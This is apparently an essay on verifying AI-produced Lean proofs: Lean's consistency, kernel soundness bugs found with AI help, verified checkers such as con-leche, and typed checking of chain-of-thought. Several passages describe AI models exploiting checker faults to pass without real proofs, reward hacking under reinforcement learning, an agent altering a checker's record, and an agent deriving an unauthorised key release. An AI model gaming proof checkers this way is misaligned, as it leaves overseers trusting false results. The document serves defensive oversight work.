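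Girard proved that every computation in System F ends in a normal form. Consistency then follows from the shapes that normal forms can have:

1. Suppose that some term without free variables has type ∀X. X. Computing it gives a normal form of the same type.
2. A normal form without free variables always begins by accepting an argument, which here is the type X. What remains is a normal term u of type X.
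3. u does not accept an argument itself, because it would then have a type of the form A → B or ∀Y. B. It must therefore be a variable, or a variable applied to arguments.
4. The only variable available is X, which is a type and not a term, so u cannot exist.

This is the counterpart of Gentzen's argument that the empty sequent has no possible last step. The difficult part is proving that computations end, because X can stand for any type, even ∀X. X → X itself. Girard therefore assigned each type a set of well-behaved terms and let the variable X range over all sets of terms with certain properties. Unlike Gentzen's proof for PA, Girard's proof involves reasoning about arbitrary sets.

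Consistency is a far weaker result than normalisation here, and it has a much easier proof. Let each type variable be true or false, read A → B as "if A then B", and count ∀X. A as true if A is true for both values of X. Every type that has a term without free variables is then true, but ∀X. X is false.

### How far Gentzen's route reaches

The strength of the normalisation theorem comes from its connection with second-order arithmetic, which extends PA with quantifiers over sets of numbers. In 1953 Gaisi Takeuti conjectured that cuts can be eliminated from a sequent calculus for second-order logic. William Tait proved this in 1966, and Moto-o Takahashi and Dag Prawitz soon extended the result to higher-order logic.

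These proofs start from a sequent that has no cut-free derivation and build a structure in which the sequent is false. All the rules, including cut, preserve truth in that structure, so the sequent has no derivation with cuts either. Every derivable sequent therefore has a cut-free derivation, but these proofs give no method for turning a derivation with cuts into a cut-free one. Girard's theorem also implies Takeuti's conjecture and provides such a method.

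PRA proves that Takeuti's conjecture, the normalisation of System F and the 1-consistency of second-order arithmetic are all equivalent. A theory is 1-consistent if, whenever it proves that some number passes a computable test, some number does pass. This implies consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem, if second-order arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove the conjecture. The proofs by Tait and Girard use assumptions about arbitrary sets that go beyond those of second-order arithmetic. An assessor who doubts that theory therefore gains much less from them than someone who doubts PA can gain from Gentzen's proof.

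An ordinal analysis like Gentzen's for PA would avoid these assumptions about sets. In 1967 Takeuti gave one for a part of second-order arithmetic in which the definition of a set may contain one quantifier over all sets of numbers. Michael Rathjen later covered definitions with two alternating quantifiers of this kind. Since 2023, Toshiyasu Arai and Henry Towsner have released analyses that cover all of second-order arithmetic. Lean is much stronger, and proves the consistency of both second-order arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An ordinal analysis of Lean would therefore have to go beyond ZFC.

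### A computation in Lean that never ends

Even the weaker claim that every term in Lean has a normal form cannot be proved, because some terms have none. *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality* (Abel and Coquand, 2019) refuted Benjamin Werner's conjecture that terms in a closely related theory always normalise. Its counterexamples also run in Lean 3.4.2.

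The counterexamples use an operation called cast, which converts a term of type A into a term of type B, given a derivation of A = B. If A and B are definitionally equal, cast returns the original term without examining the derivation, which could rest on an axiom or even on a false assumption.

Let T be the true proposition ∀A, A → A, where A ranges over all propositions, and let id be the identity function on T. Define two terms:

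- delta, of type T → T, takes a term z of type T and returns z (T → T) id z.
- omega, of type T, takes a proposition A and a derivation of A, and returns delta cast from T → T to A. The cast is allowed because A and T → T are both true, so propositional extensionality makes them equal.

Now compute delta applied to omega:

1. delta omega
2. omega (T → T) id omega, by the definition of delta
3. (delta cast from T → T to T → T) omega, by the definition of omega
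4. delta omega, because the cast is between identical types

The last line is the same as the first, so the computation repeats forever. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* gives a version for Lean 4 and an example in which checking whether a certain term of type Nat equals 1 starts the same loop. The problem therefore also arises outside derivations.

Abel and Coquand point out that this does not threaten consistency, because the looping term has type T, a true proposition. The method of proof does fail, because a supposed term of type False might also compute forever instead of reaching a normal form that we could rule out.

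Lean's axioms would be an obstacle even if every computation terminated. The axiom of choice has no computation rule, so a normal form can begin with a use of it. In System F, we could rule out a term of type ∀X. X because no variable was available to begin its normal form. In Lean, we would also have to show that the axioms never produce a term of False, which normalisation doesn't establish.

### An equality that no program can decide

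In his 2019 master's thesis, Mario Carneiro proved that definitional equality in Lean's type theory is undecidable. The proof uses the predicate Acc, for "accessible", which Lean uses to justify many recursive definitions. An element of an ordering is accessible if every descending sequence from it ends, so a recursive function can safely call itself on smaller elements.

For any program p, let f(x) check whether p has halted within x steps, returning 0 if it has and calling f(x + 1) if it hasn't. Justifying this recursion requires an ordering in which x + 1 counts as smaller than x. In that ordering, 0 is not accessible, because the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on descends forever. But Lean can still compare terms under the false assumption that 0 is accessible. Since derivations are interchangeable, the computation can treat this assumption like a genuine derivation and continue from each number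 to the next. Under the assumption, f(0) is definitionally equal to 0 exactly when p halts. No program can therefore decide definitional equality, because it would also solve the halting problem.

The kernel uses an incomplete test instead. It is designed never to equate terms that are not definitionally equal, but it can miss some that are. For example, it may accept that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c. This rarely matters in practice. In a Zulip Chat Archive (2019) discussion, Floris van Doorn reported never having come across a proof that failed for this reason, and added that a user can always give the kernel more detail. Carneiro's checker stops after 1,000 nested calls to its main functions, a limit high enough to check all of mathlib. A checker may thus reject a valid derivation, but for an overseer that is a much smaller problem than accepting an invalid one.

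Lean's developers changed its logic in 2026 in a project meant to make checkers easier to write, which Breitner (2026) calls the "Kernel Logic Renovation" in *Riemann con leche*. The main kernel changes that Lean (2026) announced in August and September repair faults in the software and add stricter checks, for example on inductive definitions. None of them restores normalisation. In April 2025, Carneiro had suggested a more fundamental change in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), removing the computation rule from types like Acc. Carneiro considered this rule the core reason for the undecidability. That change alone would not stop Abel and Coquand's loop, which does not use Acc.

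### Interpreting types as sets

Lean's consistency can be proved without computing a normal form, so it doesn't depend on any of this. The proof uses the method that worked for the file store, an interpretation that makes all the rules correct. Each type stands for a set, and each term of that type stands for a member of the set.

| In Lean | In set theory |
|---|---|
| False, or any other false proposition | the empty set |
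| a true proposition | {•}, a set with one fixed member |
| Nat | the set of natural numbers |
| A → B, for data types A and B | the set of all functions from A to B |
| ∀ x : A, P(x), where each P(x) is a proposition | {•} if every P(x) is true, otherwise the empty set |
| Prop | the set whose two members are the empty set and {•} |

Induction on the typing rules shows that every term stands for a member of the set for its type, and that definitionally equal terms stand for the same member. A term of type False would therefore stand for a member of the empty set, so Lean has no such term.

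The looping term delta omega denotes •, like every other proof of a true proposition. Proof irrelevance holds because {•} has only one member, and propositional extensionality holds because all true propositions denote the same set. The set-theoretic axiom of choice justifies Lean's version. Carneiro notes that the soundness proof covers the theory with all three axioms.

### Why the interpretation needs inaccessible cardinals

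The universes Type 0, Type 1 and so on must also be sets, and very large ones. Set theory builds its sets in stages, and each stage contains all subsets of the one before. Suppose Type 0 contains the sets that appear before some stage κ. Lean can combine any sequence of types A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on in Type 0 into a single type, which must also lie in Type 0. This means that no such sequence of stages below κ can have κ as its limit. Otherwise, the types could be chosen from later and later stages approaching κ, and their combination would appear too late to belong to Type 0.

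We can avoid this if κ is an inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable number that one cannot reach from below by forming sets of all subsets or by combining fewer than κ smaller stages. In another discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Carneiro considered using strong limit cardinals instead. ZFC proves that these exist, and they are closed under forming sets of all subsets, but the universes they give are not closed under all of Lean's dependent function types and inductive types.

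If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists. The sets that appear before an inaccessible stage of the cumulative hierarchy satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so such a proof would let ZFC prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Carneiro's 2019 result therefore needs an assumption beyond ZFC. Let ZFCₙ be ZFC with the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Carneiro proved that Lean is consistent if ZFCₙ is consistent for every n. Each derivation in Lean uses only finitely many universes and so needs only finitely many of these cardinals, but no single n is enough for every derivation.

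A 1997 result by Werner shows that no weaker assumption would suffice. Werner constructed a version of set theory inside a type theory very similar to Lean's. In this version, a set is a type A together with a function that assigns a previously constructed set to each term of A. The assigned sets are its members. If A is empty, the set is empty, and if A has one term, the set has one member. Two sets count as equal if each member of either set equals some member of the other.

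With enough universes, these sets satisfy the axioms of ZFCₙ, so a contradiction in ZFCₙ would give a contradiction in Lean. Lean is therefore consistent if and only if ZFCₙ is consistent for every n. A certificate for Lean must include this assumption: "Lean's logic derives no contradiction, provided that ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for every n."

The interpretation will not reassure anyone who doubts PA, but set theorists have studied inaccessible cardinals for nearly a century and regard them as a weak assumption among the large cardinals. It lets an assessor trust a complicated, changing type theory on the basis of a much better-known theory. An assessor who accepts only ZFC would have to check which universes a particular Lean proof needs. The abstract of the Isaac Newton Institute talk *Lean Meta-theory* mentions Carneiro's work towards a tool that would automatically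 test whether a Lean proof can be carried out in ZFC.

The assessor must also check which version of Lean the proof covers. Carneiro's 2019 proof was for Lean 3. Lean 4's kernel added nested inductive types and a new equality rule for structures, and Carneiro writes that the old proof no longer applies directly. The thesis also contained an error in its proof that a term has only one type, up to definitional equality. Carneiro now treats that claim as a conjecture, but the set interpretation can be built without it.

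A newer proof covers Lean 4 more directly. De Moura reports that everything accepted by con-leche, a verified Lean checker released in October 2026, has a model in set theory similar to Carneiro's. A verified checker also guards against software bugs, which are a separate risk from inconsistency in the logic.

### What Lean derives about numbers

A consistent system can derive falsehoods, so an assessor may want to know more than whether the system is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) imagine a mathematician who receives a Lean proof that for every number a there is a number b such that, for all c and d, the product (c + 2)(d + 2) equals neither a + b nor a + b + 2.

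As c and d vary, c + 2 and d + 2 run through all numbers from 2 upwards, so their product runs through all composite numbers. The statement therefore means that beyond every number a there are two numbers, differing by 2, that are not composite. (For small a, the numbers 0 and 1 also qualify, but this doesn't matter because the statement must hold for every a.) This statement is the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes such as 11 and 13.

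The mathematician accepts ZFC and the inaccessible cardinals, and so accepts that Lean is consistent. But a consistent system could prove the twin prime conjecture even if the conjecture were false. Hilbert's argument about false sums covers only statements that a calculation could refute, and if there were a last pair of twin primes, no calculation could show that no further pair exists.

The Riemann hypothesis is different because mathematicians have proved it equivalent to a list of inequalities, one for each whole number, and a finite calculation would expose any inequality that failed. If the hypothesis were false, Lean could carry out that calculation and derive the negation of the hypothesis. So if Lean is consistent, the proof that Alpöge released establishes that the hypothesis is true, provided the kernel and the formal statement are right.

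Knowing that Lean and a set theory are consistent under the same conditions doesn't settle the twin prime case either. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of ZFC and ZFC with the added axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. If one is consistent, so is the other, but a proof in the extended theory would hardly persuade anyone. They therefore prove the stronger result that a statement of second-order arithmetic has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in ZFCₙ for some n. If Lean proves the twin prime conjecture, so does a set theory whose axioms the mathematician already accepts as true.

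Bresolin and Mamino use Werner's sets to carry results from set theory to Lean. If ZFCₙ proves a statement about numbers, Lean proves that the statement holds of the numbers inside Werner's version of set theory. They show that these numbers match Lean's own type Nat, with the same addition and multiplication, and that the sets of numbers match too, so the statement also holds of Nat. They have checked this matching in Lean 4.

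The proof of the other direction uses Carneiro's interpretation. If Lean has a term for the statement, set theory proves that the corresponding set has a member. Since Nat is interpreted as a copy of the ordinary natural numbers, that set has a member only if the statement is true of them.

Bresolin and Mamino describe the set theory as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, but the theorem holds only if this means a list of axioms, one for each n, that at least n of them exist. A single axiom that infinitely many exist would be stronger, because with it ZFC would prove that every theory ZFCₙ is consistent, and therefore that Lean is consistent. Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

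The result also depends on translating each statement in the usual way, with numbers as terms of Nat in Lean and as the standard finite ordinals in set theory. Inside Lean, one can build an artificial model of set theory whose "numbers" include a code for a contradiction in ZFC. If we translated statements as claims about these numbers, Lean would prove a false statement about consistency.

Second-order arithmetic covers a good deal of analysis, because sets of numbers can encode real numbers and continuous functions. It cannot quantify over all functions from real numbers to real numbers, so the theorem does not apply to statements that do. For statements the theorem covers, one could in principle translate a Lean proof into a proof in set theory and check it with a different proof assistant. Bresolin and Mamino suggest Isabelle/ZF, but someone would first have to formalise Carneiro's interpretation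 in it.

### A model of New Foundations

Researchers have also used Lean to prove another theory consistent by constructing a model. In 1937 the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed New Foundations, a set theory that allows a set of all sets and avoids the usual paradoxes by restricting which formulas define a set. Its consistency remained an open question for decades. Randall Holmes had claimed to have a proof since 2010, and the Con(NF) project's *New Foundations is consistent* presents a Lean version of the difficult part of that proof.

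New Foundations is consistent exactly when another system, tangled type theory, is. That theory assigns each set a level, and a set's members can come from any lower level. One unusual axiom is that the members from any one lower level determine the whole set. If two sets at level 5 differ, for example, they must differ in their members from every level from 0 to 4. This makes models very hard to construct. The Lean code builds a model level by level and checks that it satisfies a finite list of axioms for the theory. The step from tangled type theory back to New Foundations is still a proof on paper.

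This construction uses only cardinals that exist in ZFC, so the mathematical argument needs no inaccessible cardinals. Anyone who relies on the Lean code must also trust Lean, but Lean only needs to be consistent here, because a calculation would reveal any contradiction in tangled type theory.

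## Verifying the program that checks the derivations

The set-theoretic model of Lean covers only derivations that follow Lean's rules, and a program checks whether they do. If that program has a bug, it can accept something the rules forbid. Suppose the file store's checker confirms that approved(minutes) and approved(f) → release(f) are axioms, but never checks that both concern the same file. An agent can then submit release(keys), and the checker will accept it. The proof that release(keys) has no derivation is still correct, but the file store can release the keys anyway.

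A mistake in Lean's kernel can let it accept a proof of False, from which every other statement can be proved. Programmers call this a soundness bug. Faults in Lean's commands and libraries matter less, because the kernel can still reject the bad proofs they produce.

### Faults that AI helped to find

Kernels used to have a very good record. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. AI models then became good at finding such bugs. In *Who Watches the Provers?* (March 2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, reported seven soundness bugs that people had found in Rocq's kernel with the help of AI.

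The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) announces a fix for a fault in Lean that Patrick Hulin found with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a fault in its kernel.

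Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix one hour later (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a gap in Lean's theory, so it does not affect Carneiro's consistency proof.

Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several other programming mistakes, which the developers fixed. The September release of Lean fixed three soundness faults found in adversarial testing with AI.

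These were mostly deliberate searches. An overseer also needs to know whether a model would exploit such a fault unprompted to avoid finding a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. In the LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a bettor named Max wagers that it will happen. Max argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing the check, and that such training consistently produces models that cheat.

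Breitner observed how agents have behaved so far, while Max argues about what training will reward. An overseer doesn't have to settle the disagreement, because models can already find these faults when asked. A checker that guards anything valuable should therefore withstand a model that tries to find them.

Even so, checked mathematics is no less reliable than unchecked mathematics. Xena reports that a sign error has already led to the retraction of three October papers from OpenAI that had no Lean code.

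### Separate processes and separate programs

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it. These programs share a process with the kernel, so a hostile one can interfere with the kernel directly. Hulin's fault could be exploited only in this way. The remedy is to export the finished proof as plain data, which runs no code, and check the export in a separate process. Lean's comparator tool works on such exports and also confirms that the theorem proved is the one requested.

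Some people suggested restricting which programs a Lean file may contain. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can also write the compiled files directly, so the kernel must reject bad input whatever produced it.

Exporting doesn't help if the kernel would accept the bad proof anyway. The Lean Language Reference warns that some of the faults survive the export, so they affect comparator too unless the user also runs an independent kernel. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Because it shares no code with the official kernel, the same bug is unlikely to be in both.

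The Collatz disproof nevertheless passed a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's kernel and nanoda had unrelated faults, and a single file exploited both. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and Bailey's project had fixed it, a week before the report about Lean's kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the earlier report. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find such faults had recently become available.

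Two kernels protect much better against accidents than against an adversary. If each kernel accepted one in a thousand random bad proofs, and their errors were independent, both would accept about one in a million. That estimate doesn't apply to an adversary, who can keep searching until one file gets past both. A second kernel still makes this harder, because the adversary needs an unrepaired fault in each. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) accordingly urges anyone who must allow for malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

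Checkers also differ in how independent they are. Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is translated from the official code. With another fault that summer, according to the Lean Language Reference, it was nanoda that accepted the false proof along with the official kernel, while the developers believe that lean4lean does not have the fault. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection that tests them on the same problems, including past exploits.

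### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz affair. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), he argues that proof assistants don't need to store derivations. Robin Milner showed how to do without them in the 1970s. In Milner's design, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only the functions that carry out the rules of inference can create a value of that type. Any theorem in memory must therefore have been derived by the rules, so the program can discard the steps.

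Lean stores every derivation, partly so that other programs can recheck it. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car that then fails to start.

Paulson also objects to how much these kernels contain. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, and the July fault was in the code for a complicated kind of inductive type. In HOL Light and HOL4, the kernel has only a few basic axioms and rules. Code outside the kernel uses these to construct inductive types and recursive functions. This construction is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few. For anyone whose main concern is soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

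Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every fault Selsam found. This weakens Paulson's first argument but does not quite refute it, because the faults came from a search for bugs and had not led anyone to believe a false theorem. Stored derivations also let an overseer examine a derivation from an untrusted model without running any of the model's code, a use Paulson does not discuss.

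The second argument is stronger, and some of Breitner's work supports it. In August 2026 he released a tool that constructs any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the constructed version obeys the expected rules. Paulson had wondered why type theories could not do this. However, the constructed rules hold as theorems, whereas the kernel applies its built-in rules automatically whenever it compares two terms. Moving these built-in rules out of the kernel would simplify it but make derivations longer.

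An overseer who is free to choose the calculus can follow Paulson's advice further than Lean's developers can. A checker for the file store needs to match formulas and apply modus ponens, and such a program is fairly easy to prove correct.

### Con-leche, a checker with a consistency proof

Testing and extra kernels reduce the number of faults but can't show that none are left. Showing that requires proving a theorem about the checking program.

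In a less ambitious first attempt at the end of July 2026, Breitner asked the AI model Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a simple system of set theory. Whenever the program judged two expressions equal, it would prove that they stand for the same set. Whenever it gave a term a type, it would prove that the term's set is a member of the type's set. Each accepted derivation would then come with its own justification, so nobody would need a proof about the whole program.

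The prototype handled a sizeable part of mathlib but was too slow for practical use because it had to carry large set-theoretic formulas around and repeat some type checks just to obtain facts for the justifications. As with cut elimination, the remedy is to prove once that the procedure works, then run it without the extra steps.

Con-leche, released in October 2026, takes this second approach. De Moura calls it the first kernel for Lean that is written in Lean and proved consistent. The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the collection of definitions, axioms and theorems that a Lean development builds up. The model follows Carneiro's.

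An environment that contains a proof of False has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept it. The theorem would be false for a checker with the July fault, so anyone trying to prove it would get stuck at the missing check. De Moura makes this point about lean4lean, whose unfinished proof had not yet reached inductive types when the fault became known.

The theorem restricts what con-leche accepts but guarantees nothing about what it rejects, so a program that rejected every file would also satisfy it. The evidence that con-leche is useful in practice comes from de Moura's measurements. On all of mathlib, con-leche executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel, and with eight threads it finishes in about 100 seconds. The proof adds no running time, because it was complete before anyone used the checker.

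Claude (Fable and Opus) wrote both the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Breitner. The official Lean kernel then checked the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses to make sure that "accepts" and "model" mean what they should.

Beyond that, anyone who relies on con-leche's verdict must still trust:

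1. **The set theory.** The proof assumes that the set theory in which the models live is consistent. Some outside assumption is unavoidable, given the limits on what a system can certify about itself.
2. **The official kernel.** It checked the proof about con-leche, and a soundness bug could have let a bad proof through. Since the proof is an ordinary Lean development, nanoda and other kernels can recheck it. Con-leche's own approval would add little, because a faulty checker might approve anything.
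3. **The compiler and the runtime.** The proof is about con-leche's source code. A compiler turns this into machine instructions, which rely on Lean's runtime for tasks such as managing memory and calculating with very large numbers.

The third item is a real concern. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a fault in Lean's runtime that made Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. Ilunga's team at the security company Trail of Bits found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The kernel's logic was not at fault. A proof about the kernel's source code would not have revealed the problem, because such a proof assumes that the runtime works correctly.

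### Con-ron and lean4lean

To guard against faults in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm, meaning it accepts only what the algorithm allows. Con-leche's theorem therefore also holds for con-ron.

The programs con-leche and con-ron use different compilers and runtimes. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both have the same fault, so agreement between the programs gives strong protection against compiler and runtime errors. It gives no extra protection against a mistake in the set theory or in the proof the two programs share.

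Lean4lean's code follows the official C++ kernel very closely, so a proof that lean4lean is correct would also thoroughly test the official kernel's design. Carneiro has worked on the proof for several years. In October 2026 de Moura expected it within a few months, and in early December Breitner passed on rumours that AI had finished it, though nobody had published it.

All these proofs must be updated when the systems they cover change. Lean's developers are revising the kernel's logic, and Breitner updates con-leche and its proof with each revision. A certificate should therefore list the versions of both the checker and Lean.

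Lean now includes nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command runs all four and the official kernel on an export. The command also runs a variant of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory, whereas the ordinary kernel might give a wrong answer without warning.

### The Riemann proof as a test at scale

AI has produced proofs far longer than the ones these programs were built to check. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. In March 2026, the company Math Inc. used AI to produce a proof of similar length about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, which later editing cut to about 200,000 lines. In September, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and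 took 11 days. By comparison, Mathlib, which has more than 700 contributors, has 2.5 million lines.

Software verification produces even larger files. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

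The new checkers were applied to Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a result that mathematicians badly wanted to be sure of. On the day the proof was released, Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran a series of checks and posted the results. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the library has 175,187 modules. The exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes and contains about 1.47 million declarations.

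| Checker | Language | What has been proved about it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | nothing | accepted every module |
| nanoda | Rust | nothing | accepted the export in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | proof not yet published | accepted every module, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| con-leche | Lean | every accepted environment has a set-theoretic model | accepted the export in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
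| con-ron | Rust | it follows con-leche's algorithm | accepted, after an older version declined |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because they did not support one of its inductive types, not because they had found an error. A newer con-leche that supports the type accepted the proof the same evening. The Lean community blog listed con-ron among the successful checkers the next day.

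Dozens of people compiled the library themselves and obtained the same export, so the checkers ran on what Alpöge had published. Two tools, comparator and a mode of con-leche, compared the theorem with a short file containing only mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Sutherland confirmed that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's usual three.

Claude found the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code. If Claude had a systematic blind spot, or a motive to deceive, it might have affected all three. The official kernel and nanoda are the best protection against this, because other people wrote them before con-leche existed. The export is also public, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks.

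Using different checkers also matters because the library compiles with Lean 4.33.1, which still has the runtime fault that Ilunga reported. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, and con-leche is built with Lean 4.36.0 under Sutherland's instructions, a version that fixes the fault.

Larger proofs will be harder to check this way. De Moura mentions a repository of more than 50 million lines for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. If export size grew in proportion to the number of lines, as measured on the Riemann proof, a billion lines would produce an export of about 3.6 terabytes. De Moura says that the current approach to external checking does not scale that far. Lean's developers are working on more compact exports and on incremental checking, which would examine only what has changed. Incremental checking would also require protecting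 the record of what a checker has already accepted, because an agent that could alter the record could add a false theorem without submitting a derivation.

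## Translating a model's reasoning into formal steps

The checkers described so far take formal derivations as input, but language models usually reason in ordinary sentences. An overseer who wants a logical guarantee about those sentences must first translate them into a formal calculus.

### Why Gentzen's theorem does not apply directly

Gentzen's proof of the Hauptsatz is an induction over derivations, with one case for each rule that could come last, so it requires a complete list of the rules. The list is short for LK and also for the SMT solver Z3, whose proofs use 36 rules (Xie and Wang, 2026, *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*).

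A language model has no such list of rules. It computes each next word from all the preceding text, using billions of numbers set during training. We could treat this computation as one rule that leads from any text to a continuation. But nothing in a prompt has to reappear in the reply, so there is no subformula property to prove and no cut formula to make smaller.

A model's assertions can also change with context. In LK, adding assumptions never makes a derivable conclusion underivable, but a model may accept "the minutes are approved" in one conversation and reject it in another because the user sounds doubtful. If we counted everything a model asserts as a theorem, we would soon find contradictions. These contradictions don't lead the model to assert everything, because it doesn't apply the rules of logic to all its past statements. But if a translator collected those statements into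 one classical theory, every statement would be derivable from it by explosion.

Xie and Wang measured how well models can reconstruct a solver's deductions. They used language models to turn Z3's proofs about Rust programs into readable steps, which a verification tool then checked. Z3's proof for one small program was 10,003 lines long, and about 82% of those lines were low-level reasoning such as x = x. In 1,988 tasks, they removed some of the readable steps and asked ten models to restore them. The models often succeeded when the surrounding steps were present, but their performance dropped sharply when even a modest number of those were missing. Newer models may do better, but a high score on a sample of tasks would still not supply a list of rules.

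The alternative is to leave the model as it is and check what it writes against a calculus that someone else has defined.

### Typing the steps of a calculation

In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) applies the Curry–Howard correspondence to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. GPT-5 receives a school arithmetic word problem from the GSM8K collection and writes a small program. For a bush with 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 single ones, the program computes 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187.

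The model writes three programs for each question. Each value in a program has a type made up of a kind of number and a unit, such as dollars or a count of things. A checker tests whether each operation has suitable inputs, whether the units fit, and whether a chain of operations connects the premises to the answer. The system chooses the answer by a vote among the programs that pass, and abstains if none do. A relaxed version of the check ignores units, while a strict version requires correct units in at least 80% of operations.

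| Result on 199 questions | Answer only, no steps | Relaxed check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an accepted program | – | 70.4% | 56.3% |
| Questions answered correctly | 19.6% | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| Accepted programs with the right answer | – | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Rejected programs with the right answer | – | 40.9% | 42.4% |

The jump from 19.6% to 69.8% overstates what the check achieved, because the baseline model gave an answer without writing any steps. A fairer comparison would be the 35.7% that Perrier reports for a vote among all the programs without the check. But the paper's counts imply that 762 of 1,200 programs, or 63.5%, had the right answer before any filtering, which is hard to reconcile with 35.7%. The total of 1,200 also doesn't match three programs for each of 199 questions, which would make 597. Perrier mentions that outputs were often cut off, which may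 be why GPT-5 did so badly on school arithmetic. The finding that accepted programs were right about twice as often as rejected ones is probably more reliable than the jump from 19.6% to 69.8%.

The types are also too coarse to show that an answer is correct. The answer's type is "a count", so the program, read as a derivation, proves only that some count exists. The incorrect program 6 + 20 + 67 = 93 has the same type as the correct one and would pass both checks. The strict check can even reject a correct answer. In one of Perrier's examples, a program correctly calculates that spending $500 in May and $60 less in June totals $940, but it fails the check because it labels the 60 as a count instead of dollars.

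### A typed chain with a false premise

Types that express propositions do more. Suppose an agent that wants to release the keys writes:

"The log shows that the owner approved the keys file, and the virus scanner passed it. So the file is approved and scanned. It is therefore approved, and approved files may be released. So I may release the keys."

Let a stand for the evidence of approval, s for the evidence of the scan, and r for the policy's rule ∀f (approved(f) → release(f)). The chain becomes:

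1. a : approved(keys), from the log
2. s : scanned(keys), from the scanner
3. (a, s) : approved(keys) ∧ scanned(keys)
4. first (a, s) : approved(keys)
5. r keys (first (a, s)) : release(keys)

Lines 3 and 4 are a detour, because they form a pair only to take its first member. Normalisation replaces first (a, s) with a, and the whole chain becomes r keys a, which still has type release(keys). The scan no longer appears, so the assessor can see that the release never depended on it.

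Suppose the owner never approved the keys and the log entry is the clerk's mistake. The program is still correctly typed before and after normalisation. Normalisation removes only detours, so the false premise a remains. But the mistake is easier to find, because the assessor now has only a and r to check.

Whether the release could be derived also depended on how the first sentence was translated. The agent wrote that the log *shows* an approval. A more cautious translator would write this in the notation of authorisation logic as "log says approved(keys)", and the release would then have no derivation unless the policy included a rule for trusting the log.

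### Checking each step with a solver

VeriCoT, a system from the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon Web Services, handles ordinary prose. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe how it processes each step of the reasoning:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula. If it repeatedly fails, the system marks the step as untranslatable.
2. Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts what the system has already accepted. If it does, the system reports a contradiction and leaves the formula out.
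3. If the formula follows from what the system has accepted, the system accepts it too.
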